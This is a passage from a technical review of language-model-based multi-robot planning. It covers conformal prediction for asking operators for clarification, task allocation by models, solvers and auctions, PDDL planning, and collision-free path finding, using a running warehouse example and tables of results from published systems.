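KnowNo, a method from 2023, made this approach popular for robots that plan with language models. The model writes several possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, and conformal prediction is used to select which ones to keep. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two related methods on AmbiK. LAP multiplies the model's probabilities by feasibility scores, much as SayCan does. LofreeCP works without access to probabilities by sampling many answers and using measures such as how often each one appears. For comparison, the researchers also had the model label its best answer "certain" or "uncertain".

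The dataset has 1,000 pairs of commands that differ as little as possible. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into either "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. A good detector would ask about only the second command. The researchers used 100 examples for calibration, with a target of 80%, and 800 for testing. The table gives the share of commands for which each method asked for help.

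| Method | Model | Clear commands | Commands that depend on preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% |
| LAP | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% |
| "Certain" or "uncertain" | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| "Certain" or "uncertain" | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

No method asked noticeably more often about the ambiguous commands. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the simple "certain" label may be more effective than the conformal methods, because its answers more often contained the intended action. That may make it better for choosing an action, but it never asks, so it is useless for deciding when to ask. They also measured directly how often each method distinguished the two versions of a command. The paper reports these results inconsistently, so the rates of asking are a safer guide. According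 to the text, only LofreeCP reached 10%, but the results table lists KnowNo at between 16% and 40% with most models.

KnowNo did better on the 300 tasks that came with it. When Ivanova and colleagues reran it on those tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 79%, close to its original result, but asked for help on at least 80%. By their count, only 170 of the 300 tasks are ambiguous, so KnowNo must have asked about at least 70 clear ones.

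All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the rates are out of date. The test design is still useful because a detector that does well on ambiguous commands may be asking for clarification every time, and only testing it on paired clear commands will show this.

### From one command to a whole mission

A guarantee for a single decision weakens quickly over a mission. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.5% per step, which means far more calibration data and questions. The steps also aren't independent, because what R3 should do next depends on what R1 has already done. Later prompts therefore no longer look like a random sample of commands.

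Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, solve this by calibrating on whole missions. Their planner, S-ATLAS, gives each past mission i a single score, based on the decision where the model did worst:

$$\bar{r}_i = 1 - \min_{k}\; g\big(s_i(k) \mid \ell_i(k)\big)$$

Here s_i(k) is the right action at decision k, ℓ_i(k) is the prompt at that point, and g is the model's confidence in the action. If a mission has four decisions and the model's confidence in the right actions was 0.90, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.95, the mission's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The rest of the calculation is the same as for single commands, with missions in place of commands. A threshold low enough to include the right action with the lowest confidence also includes the right actions at all the other decisions, so with the chosen probability,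 the set contains the right action at every step of the mission.

S-ATLAS gives each robot its own language-model agent, and the robots choose their actions in turn. Each robot's prompt contains the possible actions, the known objects, the mission and every decision so far. Software obtains the model's confidence in each possible action and keeps the actions that score above a threshold. If one action is left, the robot chooses it, and the software adds the choice to the next robot's prompt. If several are left, the robots can redo the step in a different order. If several still remain, the operator picks one of them or halts the mission. The robots begin to move only when the plan is complete.

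S-ATLAS plans for one robot at a time, which keeps the calculation small. In the test setting, each robot had 28 possible decisions, so S-ATLAS scores 15 × 28 = 420 options for 15 robots. A planner that chose for all 15 jointly would have to score 28¹⁵ combinations, about 5 × 10²¹. Planning for one robot at a time also shows the operator which robot needs help. With two robots, Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked for help with 8% of decisions and took 4 minutes to plan, while the joint planner asked for help with 30% and took 24 minutes.

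Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with one to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, about 94.6% of the plans were correct, and with a target of 95%, about 96.6%. The share of decisions that needed the operator's help depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Help needed, 90% target | Help needed, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
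| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 40% |

These tests did not reorder the robots, to reduce the number of calls to the model. In a separate trial on five cases where a robot was unsure, changing the order resolved two. In one of them, robot 1 could not decide whether to go to a water bottle or to the closed fridge that contained it. When robot 2 went first, the fridge was the only option left. The reported success rates don't measure how such retries affect reliability.

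The table also shows that a request for help does not always mean the operator was unclear. Every model was given the same missions, yet Llama 2 needed help over five times as often as GPT-3.5 at the 90% target. Most of those extra questions must come from the weaker model's trouble with planning. An operator asked "north gate or south gate?" cannot tell whether the instruction was ambiguous or the model had trouble planning.

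### Training the model to need less help

The threshold only sorts the probabilities that the model supplies. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, change the probabilities themselves by fine-tuning the model with the later threshold in mind. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy L_CE, which raises the probability of the right action. CoFineLLM adds a second term, with a weight λ:

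$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda L_{CP}, \qquad L_{CP} = \text{average of } \psi \cdot \max(p_{\text{rival}} - \delta,\, 0)$$

Here δ is the probability threshold and p_rival is the probability of the strongest wrong action. The factor ψ is close to 1 if the right action is above the threshold and close to 0 if it is below. In the gate example, if δ = 0.30 and north is right, north's probability of 0.55 makes ψ about 1, and south's probability of 0.35 makes the penalty about 0.05. Training lowers south's probability until it falls below the threshold and the question becomes unnecessary. If north's probability were well below 0.30, the extra term would be nearly zero and training would first raise north's probability. Since the threshold depends on the model, the software recalculates it at regular intervals during training.

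The experiments used a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and a single robot in a grid world with six possible actions. At a 95% target, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM to 9.7%. The share of missions that needed no help was 41.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.8% with CoFineLLM. Both fine-tuned versions ended up with correct plans in 98.7% of missions.

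So most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The extra gain was largest when the target was low. At a target of 85%, the share of steps with help fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%. That is a drawback for a warehouse, where designers would want a high target. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on a robot team.

### Where the guarantee stops

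Everything above assumes that new commands resemble the calibration commands. If the warehouse opens a new gate, or a new supervisor calls the north gate "the big door", the 19 old commands no longer represent what operators say, and the 90% is no longer guaranteed, though it may still hold by luck. CoFineLLM reports a test on 80 missions in a different grid world, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, that kept the old threshold. The success rate stayed above the 95% target, at 95.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.1% with CoFineLLM. This is limited evidence, because the test covered only one mild change of environment and the four types of task stayed the same.

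Keeping the calibration set up to date is hard because the operator's answers reveal the right reading only for commands the system asked about. Someone has to go back and label the other commands too, since a set built only from commands that led to questions would not resemble the next day's commands.

The right reading must also be among the options. S-ATLAS avoids part of this problem by scoring every action on a fixed list, but free-form commands rarely come with a complete list of readings. Wang, He and Kantaros also tried having GPT-3.5 write four joint options for the team at each step. The options included a valid one 95% of the time for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. With three robots, asking for up to ten options instead of four barely helped. A planner can add "none of these" as a choice, but an operator who picks it then has to supply the answer.

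Missing options may also partly explain KnowNo's poor results on AmbiK. With GPT-3.5, the actions it kept contained 28% of the keywords that marked the intended action in clear commands, and only 6% in commands that depended on preference. The target was 80%. Matching keywords isn't the same as finding the right action, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Even when both assumptions hold, the 90% is an average over commands. If one command in ten mentions a gate, the system could misread every one of those and still meet its target. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 commands in each set, about one set in twelve would leave the true rate below 80%. The S-ATLAS guarantee further assumes that the operator answers correctly and that the robots carry out every action without error, so a plan that is correct with 95% probability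 will still fail if R1 drops the pallet.

### What a question costs

Asking about even a few percent of decisions can add up to many questions. A mission with three robots and eight time steps has 24 decisions. At the rates for GPT-3.5, there would be about one question per mission at the 90% target and two at the 95% target. With 15 robots, there would be five and ten. Ivanova and colleagues cite a figure of 11% for how often people ask for clarification in exchanges where one is following another's instructions, compared with 4% in ordinary conversation. But someone who answers ten questions per mission may start to pick the first option without reading it, and the guarantee depends on correct answers.

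Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the top reading is right, asking pays when

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of a mistake} > \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose a question takes 15 seconds of the operator's time and fetching the wrong pallet wastes four minutes. Asking then saves time on average only if p is below about 94%. A mistake with the gate could injure someone, so the system should ask even if p is 99%. Standard conformal prediction applies the same threshold to both. Ivanova and colleagues mention later work that improves on KnowNo by considering the risk of each action. The formula's drawback is that it needs an accurate p, which conformal prediction does not require.

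Sometimes the robots can satisfy every remaining reading of a command at once. If R1 and R3 can reach the dock without going near the north gate or the south gate, they can avoid both, and the only drawback is a longer drive. This works for restrictions because robots can usually obey two at once. It doesn't work for "bring the pallet" when the command could mean either of two pallets, because bringing both would include the wrong one.

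The wording of a question affects how much work the operator has to do to answer it. "Please clarify" leaves the operator to guess what was unclear, while a choice between two named gates is quick to answer. Davila and colleagues use a separate model to turn the five scores into a short request, such as a request to specify the location of the tissue to be cut. In a robot team, the answer should also reach every robot it concerns. S-ATLAS records the action the operator picked for R1 but not the reason, so R3 may soon need help with the same gate.

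## Dividing the tasks among the robots

Suppose the operator has confirmed that there are two pallets, P1 and P2, and that "the gate" means the north gate. The system still has to choose which two carriers to send and which pallet each one takes.

Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić proposed the standard taxonomy of such allocation problems in 2004. It sorts them by three features:

- Can a robot do one task at a time or several? A carrier with room for one pallet does one. A camera robot can watch two aisles at once.
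- Does a task need one robot or several? One carrier can move an ordinary pallet, but a very heavy one may take two.
- Does the system assign only the tasks that can start now, or does it also plan later ones? With three pallets and two carriers, the system has to decide who makes the second trip and in what order.

The warehouse command is the simplest combination: one task per robot, one robot per task, and assignment now.

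### The best assignment, worked out

Let c_ij be the cost of sending robot i to pallet j. Let x_ij be 1 if robot i takes pallet j and 0 if it doesn't. The best assignment is the solution of

$$\min \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \;\text{ for each pallet } j, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \;\text{ for each robot } i$$

The first condition gives every pallet exactly one robot, which rules out duplicate pickups like those Tuzov and colleagues recorded. The second gives no robot more than one pallet. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds each carrier needs to reach each pallet:

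| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 | 30 |
| R2 | 25 | 60 |
| R3 | 70 | 65 |

Assigning the nearest available robot to each pallet in turn does not always give the shortest total time. Here, that rule sends R1 to P1 and then R2 to P2, for a total of 80 seconds, while sending R2 to P1 and R1 to P2 takes only 55. R1 is the nearest carrier to both pallets, but it saves more time at P2, where the next-best carrier is 30 seconds slower, than at P1, where the next-best is only 5 seconds slower.

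Three robots and two pallets allow only six assignments, so a person could check them all. With twelve of each, there are about 479 million, but the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the best one without listing them all. Planning later trips as well makes the problem much harder. No known method solves every large case quickly, so software often produces a good schedule that it can't prove is the best.

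The answer also depends on facts that aren't in the table:

- If R1's battery is low, the best remaining choice is R2 to P1 and R3 to P2, which takes 90 seconds.
- If R1's way to P2 passes the north gate and the detour takes 75 seconds instead of 30, the best total is 80, with R1 going to P1 and R2 to P2.
- If R4 is parked five seconds from P1 and nobody has told the solver that R4 cannot lift, the "best" total is 35, with a camera robot going to fetch a pallet.

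Of these facts, the operator has to state only which gate to avoid. Straight-line distance can understate how far a robot must travel to reach a pallet behind a wall, so the system in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* computes travel distances around obstacles before it assigns tasks.

### Letting the language model choose

SMART-LLM, a system by Kannan and colleagues, leaves the whole allocation of tasks to a language model. It calls the model in three stages, with prompts written as Python code. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks. It then compares the skills each subtask needs with the skills of each robot, and writes down whether one robot is enough or several must work together. Finally, it writes code that assigns the subtasks to specific robots, and an interpreter runs the code.

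The researchers tested SMART-LLM on 36 household instructions in a simulator called AI2-THOR, with one to four robots. To measure the allocation separately, they kept the model's subtasks and replaced its choice of robots with a fixed rule or a random choice. The table shows the success rates for the two harder categories:

| Who chooses the robots | Robots with different skills, one per subtask | Subtasks that need several robots |
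|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 71% |
| Fixed rule | 57% | 14% |
| Random choice | 8% | 0% |

The rule did badly when the choice depended on details it didn't consider, such as an object's weight. Kannan and colleagues concede that extra constraints could fix this, but argue that engineers would have to keep adding them. The table therefore shows that GPT-4 beat an incomplete rule, which is a weaker result than beating a solver with all the facts.

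The model's choices were also unstable. In five repeat runs on randomly chosen tasks, those in the three easier categories succeeded every time, but the success rate in the hardest category averaged 48%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. When no robot had the required skill, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus declined to produce a plan, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 assigned the work to robots that couldn't do it. Newer models have replaced all four and may make this mistake less often, but nothing in the system's design prevents it.

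SMART-LLM's prompts list skills and object properties but no travel times, so in the warehouse, the model would have no basis for choosing the 55-second assignment over the 80-second one.

### Negotiation between robots

In a distributed design, several programs share the decisions for the team. In RoCo, Mandi and colleagues give each robot arm its own language model, which receives information only about that arm's abilities and observations, so the models have to exchange information. Each model ends its turn by either passing the discussion on or, once every model has had a turn, summarising everyone's actions as a final proposal. Software then checks that the proposal is correctly formatted, follows the task rules, is within the arms' reach and avoids collisions. If a check fails, the software adds the reason to every model's prompt and the discussion starts again.

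The researchers compared this discussion with a central planner, a single GPT-4 prompt with full information about all the robots. Over six tabletop tasks with 20 runs each, the central planner averaged 81% and the discussion 75%. The central planner was better at packing groceries (82% against 44%), but the discussion was better at sorting cubes (93% against 70%), where the central planner made mistakes when it had to satisfy every arm's limits at once. The discussion did respectably given that each model had less information, but the results give no reason to prefer it when one program can have all the information.

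Discussion also depends on each model accurately describing what its own robot can do. In a separate written test, GPT-4 correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions about its robot's capabilities, such as which cubes the arm could reach. If R4's model stated that R4 could lift a pallet, the other models could not check this independently.

*DynaHMRC* (2026) adds an election for leader. Each robot's model reads its teammates' self-introductions, proposes a division of labour and writes a campaign speech. The robot with the best speech may not have the best plan.

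Auctions are an older distributed method in which robots exchange numbers instead of sentences. If the carriers bid their travel times for one pallet at a time, R1 wins P1 with 20 seconds and R2 wins P2 with 60, again totaling 80 seconds. A better auction repeats the bidding and raises the price of a pallet that several robots want. Switching from P1 to P2 would add only 10 seconds to R1's trip but 35 to R2's, so R1 switches first and the total falls to 55 seconds.

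A system can also combine central and distributed methods. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming*, a central program groups nearby tasks into clusters, the robots bid for clusters, and each robot then picks tasks within the cluster it won.

### Describing the problem in PDDL

Instead of choosing the actions itself, a language model can describe the problem in a formal language and leave the search to a conventional program. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. The problem lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. For the warehouse, parts of the two might look like this:

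```lisp
; from the domain
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?r - carrier ?p - pallet ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (pallet-at ?p ?l) (empty ?r))
  :effect (and (holding ?r ?p)
               (not (pallet-at ?p ?l)) (not (empty ?r))))

; from the problem
(:init (robot-at R1 bay1) (pallet-at P1 aisle2) (empty R1))
(:goal (pallet-at P1 dock))
```

A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. It won't have R1 pick up P1 while they are in different aisles, because the precondition would be false. R4 can't pick up anything, because it isn't a carrier.

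A system can use PDDL and still leave the allocation to the language model. In *LaMMA-P* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the language model splits the command into subtasks, matches them to robots and writes a separate PDDL problem for each subtask. A planner called Fast Downward works out each robot's steps, and the language model merges the results. The planner can ensure that R1's steps fit together, but it plays no part in choosing R1 as the right robot to send.

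Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, MAT-THOR, with 70 simulated household tasks for two to four robots. Kawabe and Takano (2026), in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, later used the same benchmark. In their system, one model splits up the mission, a second layer has a model for each type of robot, and a third has one for each individual robot. The models in the third layer write PDDL for Fast Downward. When planning fails, the system uses the error message to rewrite the models' prompts, for up to five rounds, and shares useful changes among models in the same layer. All the success rates below are for GPT-4o:

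| System | Two to four subtasks | Six or more subtasks | Vague commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-LLM | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| LaMMA-P | 93% | 77% | 45% |
| Kawabe and Takano | 95% | 84% | 60% |

In LaMMA-P, much of the improvement on the long tasks came from descriptions of what each type of robot can do. When Zhang and colleagues added these descriptions to a stripped-down version, its success on those tasks rose from 10% to 52%. Kawabe and Takano's full system took 173 seconds on average. Without the prompt rewriting it took only 32 seconds, but its overall success fell from 84% to 47%. Waiting nearly three minutes may be acceptable before a long mission, but it is not worthwhile to save 25 seconds of driving.

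### Letting a solver choose the robots

To automate the choice of robots as well, designers use integer programming, which is optimisation in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. In the pallet formula above, for example, x_ij must be 0 or 1 because a robot can't take part of a pallet.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PIP-LLM*, first have a language model write a PDDL problem for the team as a whole, without naming any robots. The planner returns team actions, such as moving six units of product 3 from shelf 2 to shelf 3. Software compares the preconditions and effects of these actions to find out which can run in parallel. It then chooses robots for an action by solving

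$$\min \Big( \max_i c_i x_i,\; \sum_i c_i x_i \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Qx \ge Y, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here x_i is 1 if robot i takes part, and c_i is its travel distance. Q lists the robots' skill levels, and Y lists the levels the action requires. The solver first minimizes the longest distance any robot travels, then the total distance. If a crate requires a lifting level of 1.2 and every carrier has 1.0, the solver has to send two. An operator's request such as "don't use robot 0" becomes another constraint.

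The formula covers only one action at a time. In the warehouse, if P1 comes first, the solver sends R1, the nearest carrier, and R2 then has to take P2. The total is 80 seconds again, even though the solver made the best choice for each pallet separately.

Shi and colleagues tested PIP-LLM on 89 simulated household tasks. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. "Longest travel" is the average cost for the robot that travelled furthest:

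| Tasks | LaMMA-P, success | PIP-LLM, success | LaMMA-P, longest travel | PIP-LLM, longest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound (41) | 93% | 93% | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Complex (23) | 78% | 87% | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Vague (25) | 52% | 68% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

In another test, a language model replaced the solver while the rest of PIP-LLM stayed the same. The success rates did not change, but the longest travel rose to 6.5, 7.0 and 7.3. So the solver shortened the journeys, and the higher success rates came from the earlier steps, in which the model describes the team's goal and corrects its PDDL after error messages.

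A second test used 12 robots in a simulated warehouse. PIP-LLM completed seven of ten commands in all ten runs and the other three in 70% to 90% of runs. SMART-LLM, LaMMA-P and a simpler prompting method managed only the first command, which needed two items moved between two shelves. The other nine commands required moving goods back and forth to make room. PIP-LLM used a PDDL domain hand-written for this kind of work, with numbers for the stock and free space on each shelf. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that language models still struggle to write such a domain.

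Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, schedule all the tasks together. A language model lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take and states which must come first. It also gives each robot a fitness score f_ij between 0 and 1 for each task. The solver then minimises

$$\alpha\, C_{\max} + \beta \sum_i C_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma f_{ij}} + \tau\,\text{travel}_{ij}$$

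C_max is the makespan, the time at which the last task ends, and C_i is the time at which robot i finishes. The Greek letters are weights that the designers choose. The constraints assign each task to one capable robot, keep the tasks in order and prevent a robot from doing two at once. If the solver reaches its time limit, for example 120 seconds, FLEET uses the best schedule found so far, or holds an auction if there is none.

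Rivera and colleagues compared versions of FLEET on two-robot tasks from PARTNR, a simulated household benchmark:

| Version | Any robot, any order | Robots with different abilities | Tasks with a set order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and fitness scores | 56% | 67% | 53% | 59% |
| Auction and fitness scores | 56% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Solver alone | 41% | 27% | 49% | 39% |
| Neither | 32% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
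| SMART-LLM | 56% | 60% | 56% | 57% |

The solver alone improved results on ordered tasks from 26% to 49%, but only from 25% to 27% on tasks for robots with different abilities. Adding the fitness scores raised the latter figure to 67%, since a solver can't determine from a list of robots which of them can wash a glass. The full system beat SMART-LLM by only two percentage points on average, and SMART-LLM did slightly better on ordered tasks, so the results are too close to show that the solver design is more successful overall.

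A direct comparison of the two kinds of allocator is also inconclusive. In *RobotFleet*, Gupta, Asbery and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of plan to GPT-4 and to an integer program and measured how much of the time the robots stood idle. Idle time was lower with the integer program in four of six comparisons. In one, it was 43% with the integer program and 68% with GPT-4, but in another it was 60% with the integer program and 53% with GPT-4, and results varied by as much as 22 points. The integer program's goal was also crude, since it balanced the number of tasks per robot and ignored how long they took.

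Recent work continues to use solvers. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model directs missions that have no clear end, but a linear program assigns the robots. (A linear program allows fractions, but for the simple assignment problem it always has a best solution in whole numbers.)

### Fixing the robots but not the timetable

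*OSDAG* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) uses software only for the timing. A language model assigns a robot to every task and lists which tasks must come first. Software then builds a directed acyclic graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows run from each task to the tasks that depend on it. Whenever a robot becomes free, the scheduler gives it the first of its own tasks whose prerequisites are complete. For example, R1 can start on its second pallet while R3 is still waiting for a door to open.

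Every system used Gemini Flash in the tests, which covered five simulated tabletop tasks run ten times each. OSDAG planned in 9 to 14 seconds, while RoCo's discussions took 64 to 206 seconds. In the two tasks where flexible timing mattered, OSDAG cut the makespan from 22.7 to 15.2 seconds and from 41.6 to 26.0 seconds. Its success rates were between 80% and 100%, about the same as those of a single prompt that produces a plain list of steps. On the table-clearing task, the plain list succeeded more often (90% against 80%) but took 48 seconds instead of 26.

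Without the dependency graph, OSDAG failed every run of every task because robots reached for the same object or acted in the wrong order. The plain list did not need a graph because its order was already fixed.

OSDAG's scheduler cannot move a task to another robot. If R1's battery runs low after the plan is ready, its pallet stays assigned to R1 until the language model produces a new plan.

### Which systems ran on real robots

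| Source | System | What chooses the robots | Largest team with reported results | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | SMART-LLM | Language model | 4 | Aerial and ground robots patrolled areas and photographed objects |
| Mandi and colleagues | RoCo | Models in discussion | 3 | One arm sorted blocks with a person |
| Zhang and colleagues | LaMMA-P | Language model | 4 | None |
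| Shi and colleagues | PIP-LLM | Integer program | 12 | Three ground robots pushed boxes to set places |
| Rivera and colleagues | FLEET | Integer program or auction | 2 | Two robot dogs inspected objects with different cameras |
| Gupta and colleagues | RobotFleet | Language model or integer program | 5 | Two robots delivered cups, with a person controlling the grasping remotely |
| Kawabe and Takano | Hierarchical planner | Language models | 4 | None |
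| Canh and colleagues | OSDAG | Language model | 3 | One arm sorted cubes with a person |

Most of the physical tests are demonstrations without a success rate, but Mandi and colleagues report rates for two versions of their block-sorting task. When a person corrected the robot's mistakes, 9 out of 10 runs succeeded in one version and 8 out of 10 in the other. Without corrections, 7 and 6 succeeded. The main cause of failure was a vision model that misidentified blocks. The test used only one robot arm, so it is weak evidence about dividing work among robots.

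### The best answer to the wrong problem

A solver can produce a bad assignment if its input misdescribes what the robots can do or what a task requires. RobotFleet picks out the abilities a task needs from keywords in its description, so "take the pallet to the dock" might produce "navigation" but not "lifting", and R4 would qualify. If no assignment satisfies the constraints, RobotFleet hands out the tasks in rotation, so even an impossible task goes to some robot. FLEET rescales its fitness scores for each task so that the most suitable robot gets 1. If none of the robots can lift the pallet, the least unsuitable one can still get 1, and only FLEET's separate table of abilities can rule it out. PIP-LLM adds up skill levels across robots, which makes sense for weight but not for height, since two robots that can each reach one metre up can't reach a two-metre shelf together.

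The language model can also misidentify the objects in a command. When Shi and colleagues deliberately misspelt words in two of their warehouse commands, PIP-LLM's success rate fell to 80% and 70%. The model sometimes treated "prodcut3" as a new product instead of product 3, and a planner cannot detect this mistake.

Kawabe and Takano describe a plan with a missing dependency. The command was to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first plan failed because the fridge was closed. The system added an instruction to open it and gave that job to a second robot, which then stood in front of the fridge and blocked the way. It was then instructed to move aside, and the third attempt worked. The system caught the first mistake because the PDDL domain stated that a fridge must be open before a robot puts something in it. If the engineers had left out that rule, the planner would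 have accepted the plan.

A scheduler that gets its dependencies from a language model has less protection. Suppose R3 must clear boxes from aisle 2 before R1 can enter, but the model omits this dependency. The scheduler then starts both robots at once. This schedule appears better than the correct one because R1 doesn't have to wait. OSDAG rejects graphs that contain loops or refer to tasks that don't exist, but a graph with a missing dependency passes both checks.

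The objective can be wrong even when all the facts are correct. Suppose the drive to the dock takes any carrier 90 seconds from P1 and 20 from P2. With the 55-second assignment, R2 delivers the last pallet after 25 + 90 = 115 seconds. With the 80-second assignment, R1 delivers it after 20 + 90 = 110 seconds. The second assignment is better if a lorry is waiting for both pallets, but the first is better if the aim is to save battery. The command "Bring the pallets to the dock" doesn't specify which the operator wants, so the choice depends on the designer's formula.

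Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. A wrong ability becomes obvious when R4 reaches the pallet and can't lift it, and a missing dependency becomes obvious when R1 gets stuck behind the boxes. If the objective is wrong, both pallets still arrive and no error appears. To notice the mistake, the operator would have to compare the schedule with one for the intended objective, which nobody computed.

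## Planning routes that do not collide

Once the system has decided which carrier fetches which pallet, each carrier needs a route that keeps it clear of the others. Researchers usually study this problem, called multi-agent path finding, on a grid. Each robot has a start cell and a goal cell, and at each time step it moves to a neighbouring free cell or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same step. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also forbids two robots to swap cells in one step, since they would have to drive through each other. The planner looks for collision-free routes that minimise either the makespan, which is the time until the last robot reaches its goal, or the total number of steps that all the robots take.

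The second half of the warehouse command fits this form easily once the system has chosen a gate and a distance. Software marks the cells around the gate as blocked, so no route can use them.

### One crossing, solved by conflict-based search

Suppose R1 drives east from (0,0) to (6,0), and R2 drives north from (5,−5) to (5,1). Their aisles cross at (5,0). Each cell is a metre wide and each step takes a second. Both robots need six steps and reach the crossing at step 5.

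Conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues described in full in 2015, is a standard way to plan routes that do not collide. Its lower level plans for one robot at a time, and its upper level looks for collisions between the planned routes and adds rules to remove them. As *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) explains, such a rule bans one robot from one place at one time step. The lower level searches over pairs of place and time, so it can make a robot wait as well as move.

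1. The lower level finds the shortest route for each robot, ignoring the other. The total is 6 + 6 = 12 steps.
2. The upper level finds that both robots are at (5,0) at step 5.
3. It makes two copies of the problem. In one, R1 must not be at (5,0) at step 5. In the other, the same ban applies to R2.
4. The lower level replans only the robot with the new rule. In both copies the cheapest answer is to wait for one step, which brings the total to 13.
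5. The upper level takes the copy with the lowest total. If its routes are free of collisions, the search is over. Otherwise it splits that copy again.

Here the two copies tie, and either robot can wait. Splitting never loses a solution. *Conflict-Based Search for Connected Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) points out that in any valid set of routes, at least one of the two robots is somewhere else at step 5, so the routes obey at least one of the two rules. Extra rules can never make a route shorter, so once the copy with the shortest routes has no collisions, no other copy can lead to a shorter solution. The method therefore always finds the best solution if there is one, as *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) also states.

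This method can take a lot of computing time. If R1 and R3 meet head-on in an aisle one robot wide, making R1 wait one step only moves the collision further along. The search has to add rule after rule until one robot stays out of the aisle or goes round, and every split creates two more copies. According to *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026), optimal methods like this one don't scale to hundreds of robots, so large warehouses use faster planners that don't guarantee the best routes. These can be very reliable. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compared six planners on four standard maps, the planner LaCAM solved every case in the main test, including those in a maze and a warehouse.

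### Asking a language model for the moves

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024), in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*, tried GPT-4 Turbo as the planner. At each step, the prompt listed the moves that would not take a robot into a wall, and the model chose one for every robot. A simple program checked the choices and sent any collisions back for correction. A run failed if it took more than three times as many steps as the best solution, or if the model kept failing to correct a single step. The researchers used five combinations of starts and goals for each setting:

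| Map | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8 × 8 cells | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Rooms, 32 × 32 cells | 100% | 80% | 20% | – |
| Maze, 32 × 32 cells | 0% | – | – | – |

When the model had to write the whole plan at once, it failed almost every time, even with two robots on the empty map.

The program caught the collisions, and only one run failed because the model couldn't correct a step. In 77% of the failures, the robots went back and forth in one part of the map, and in the rest they took very long detours. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to the model's limited input length. On large maps they had to restart the conversation every seven to ten steps, and the model then had no record of where the robots had already been.

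GPT-4 Turbo was also poor at making robots wait. In one example, two robots were both headed for the same cell on their first move. If one had waited a step, both would have reached their goals within five steps. The model instead sent one of them away from its goal, and the pair took six steps.

### What newer models can do

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much better at finding routes through a map. In *Navigating Motion Agents in Dynamic and Cluttered Environments through LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on floor plans of real buildings. With one simulated traveller, o3-mini found a valid path at the first attempt in 78% of cases, while walking straight towards the goal would have worked in 37%. They also tested two and three travellers at once, allowing up to three retries after a collision, and success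 fell as the number of travellers rose.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026, *From Pixels to BFS*) gave pictures of mazes to models that could not use tools and asked for the shortest path. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes, but only four of ten larger, 20 × 20 mazes. The models typically wrote the picture out as a text grid and then tried paths one after another, so a long path could use up the answer's length limit. A model allowed to run code could avoid this by writing a short search program.

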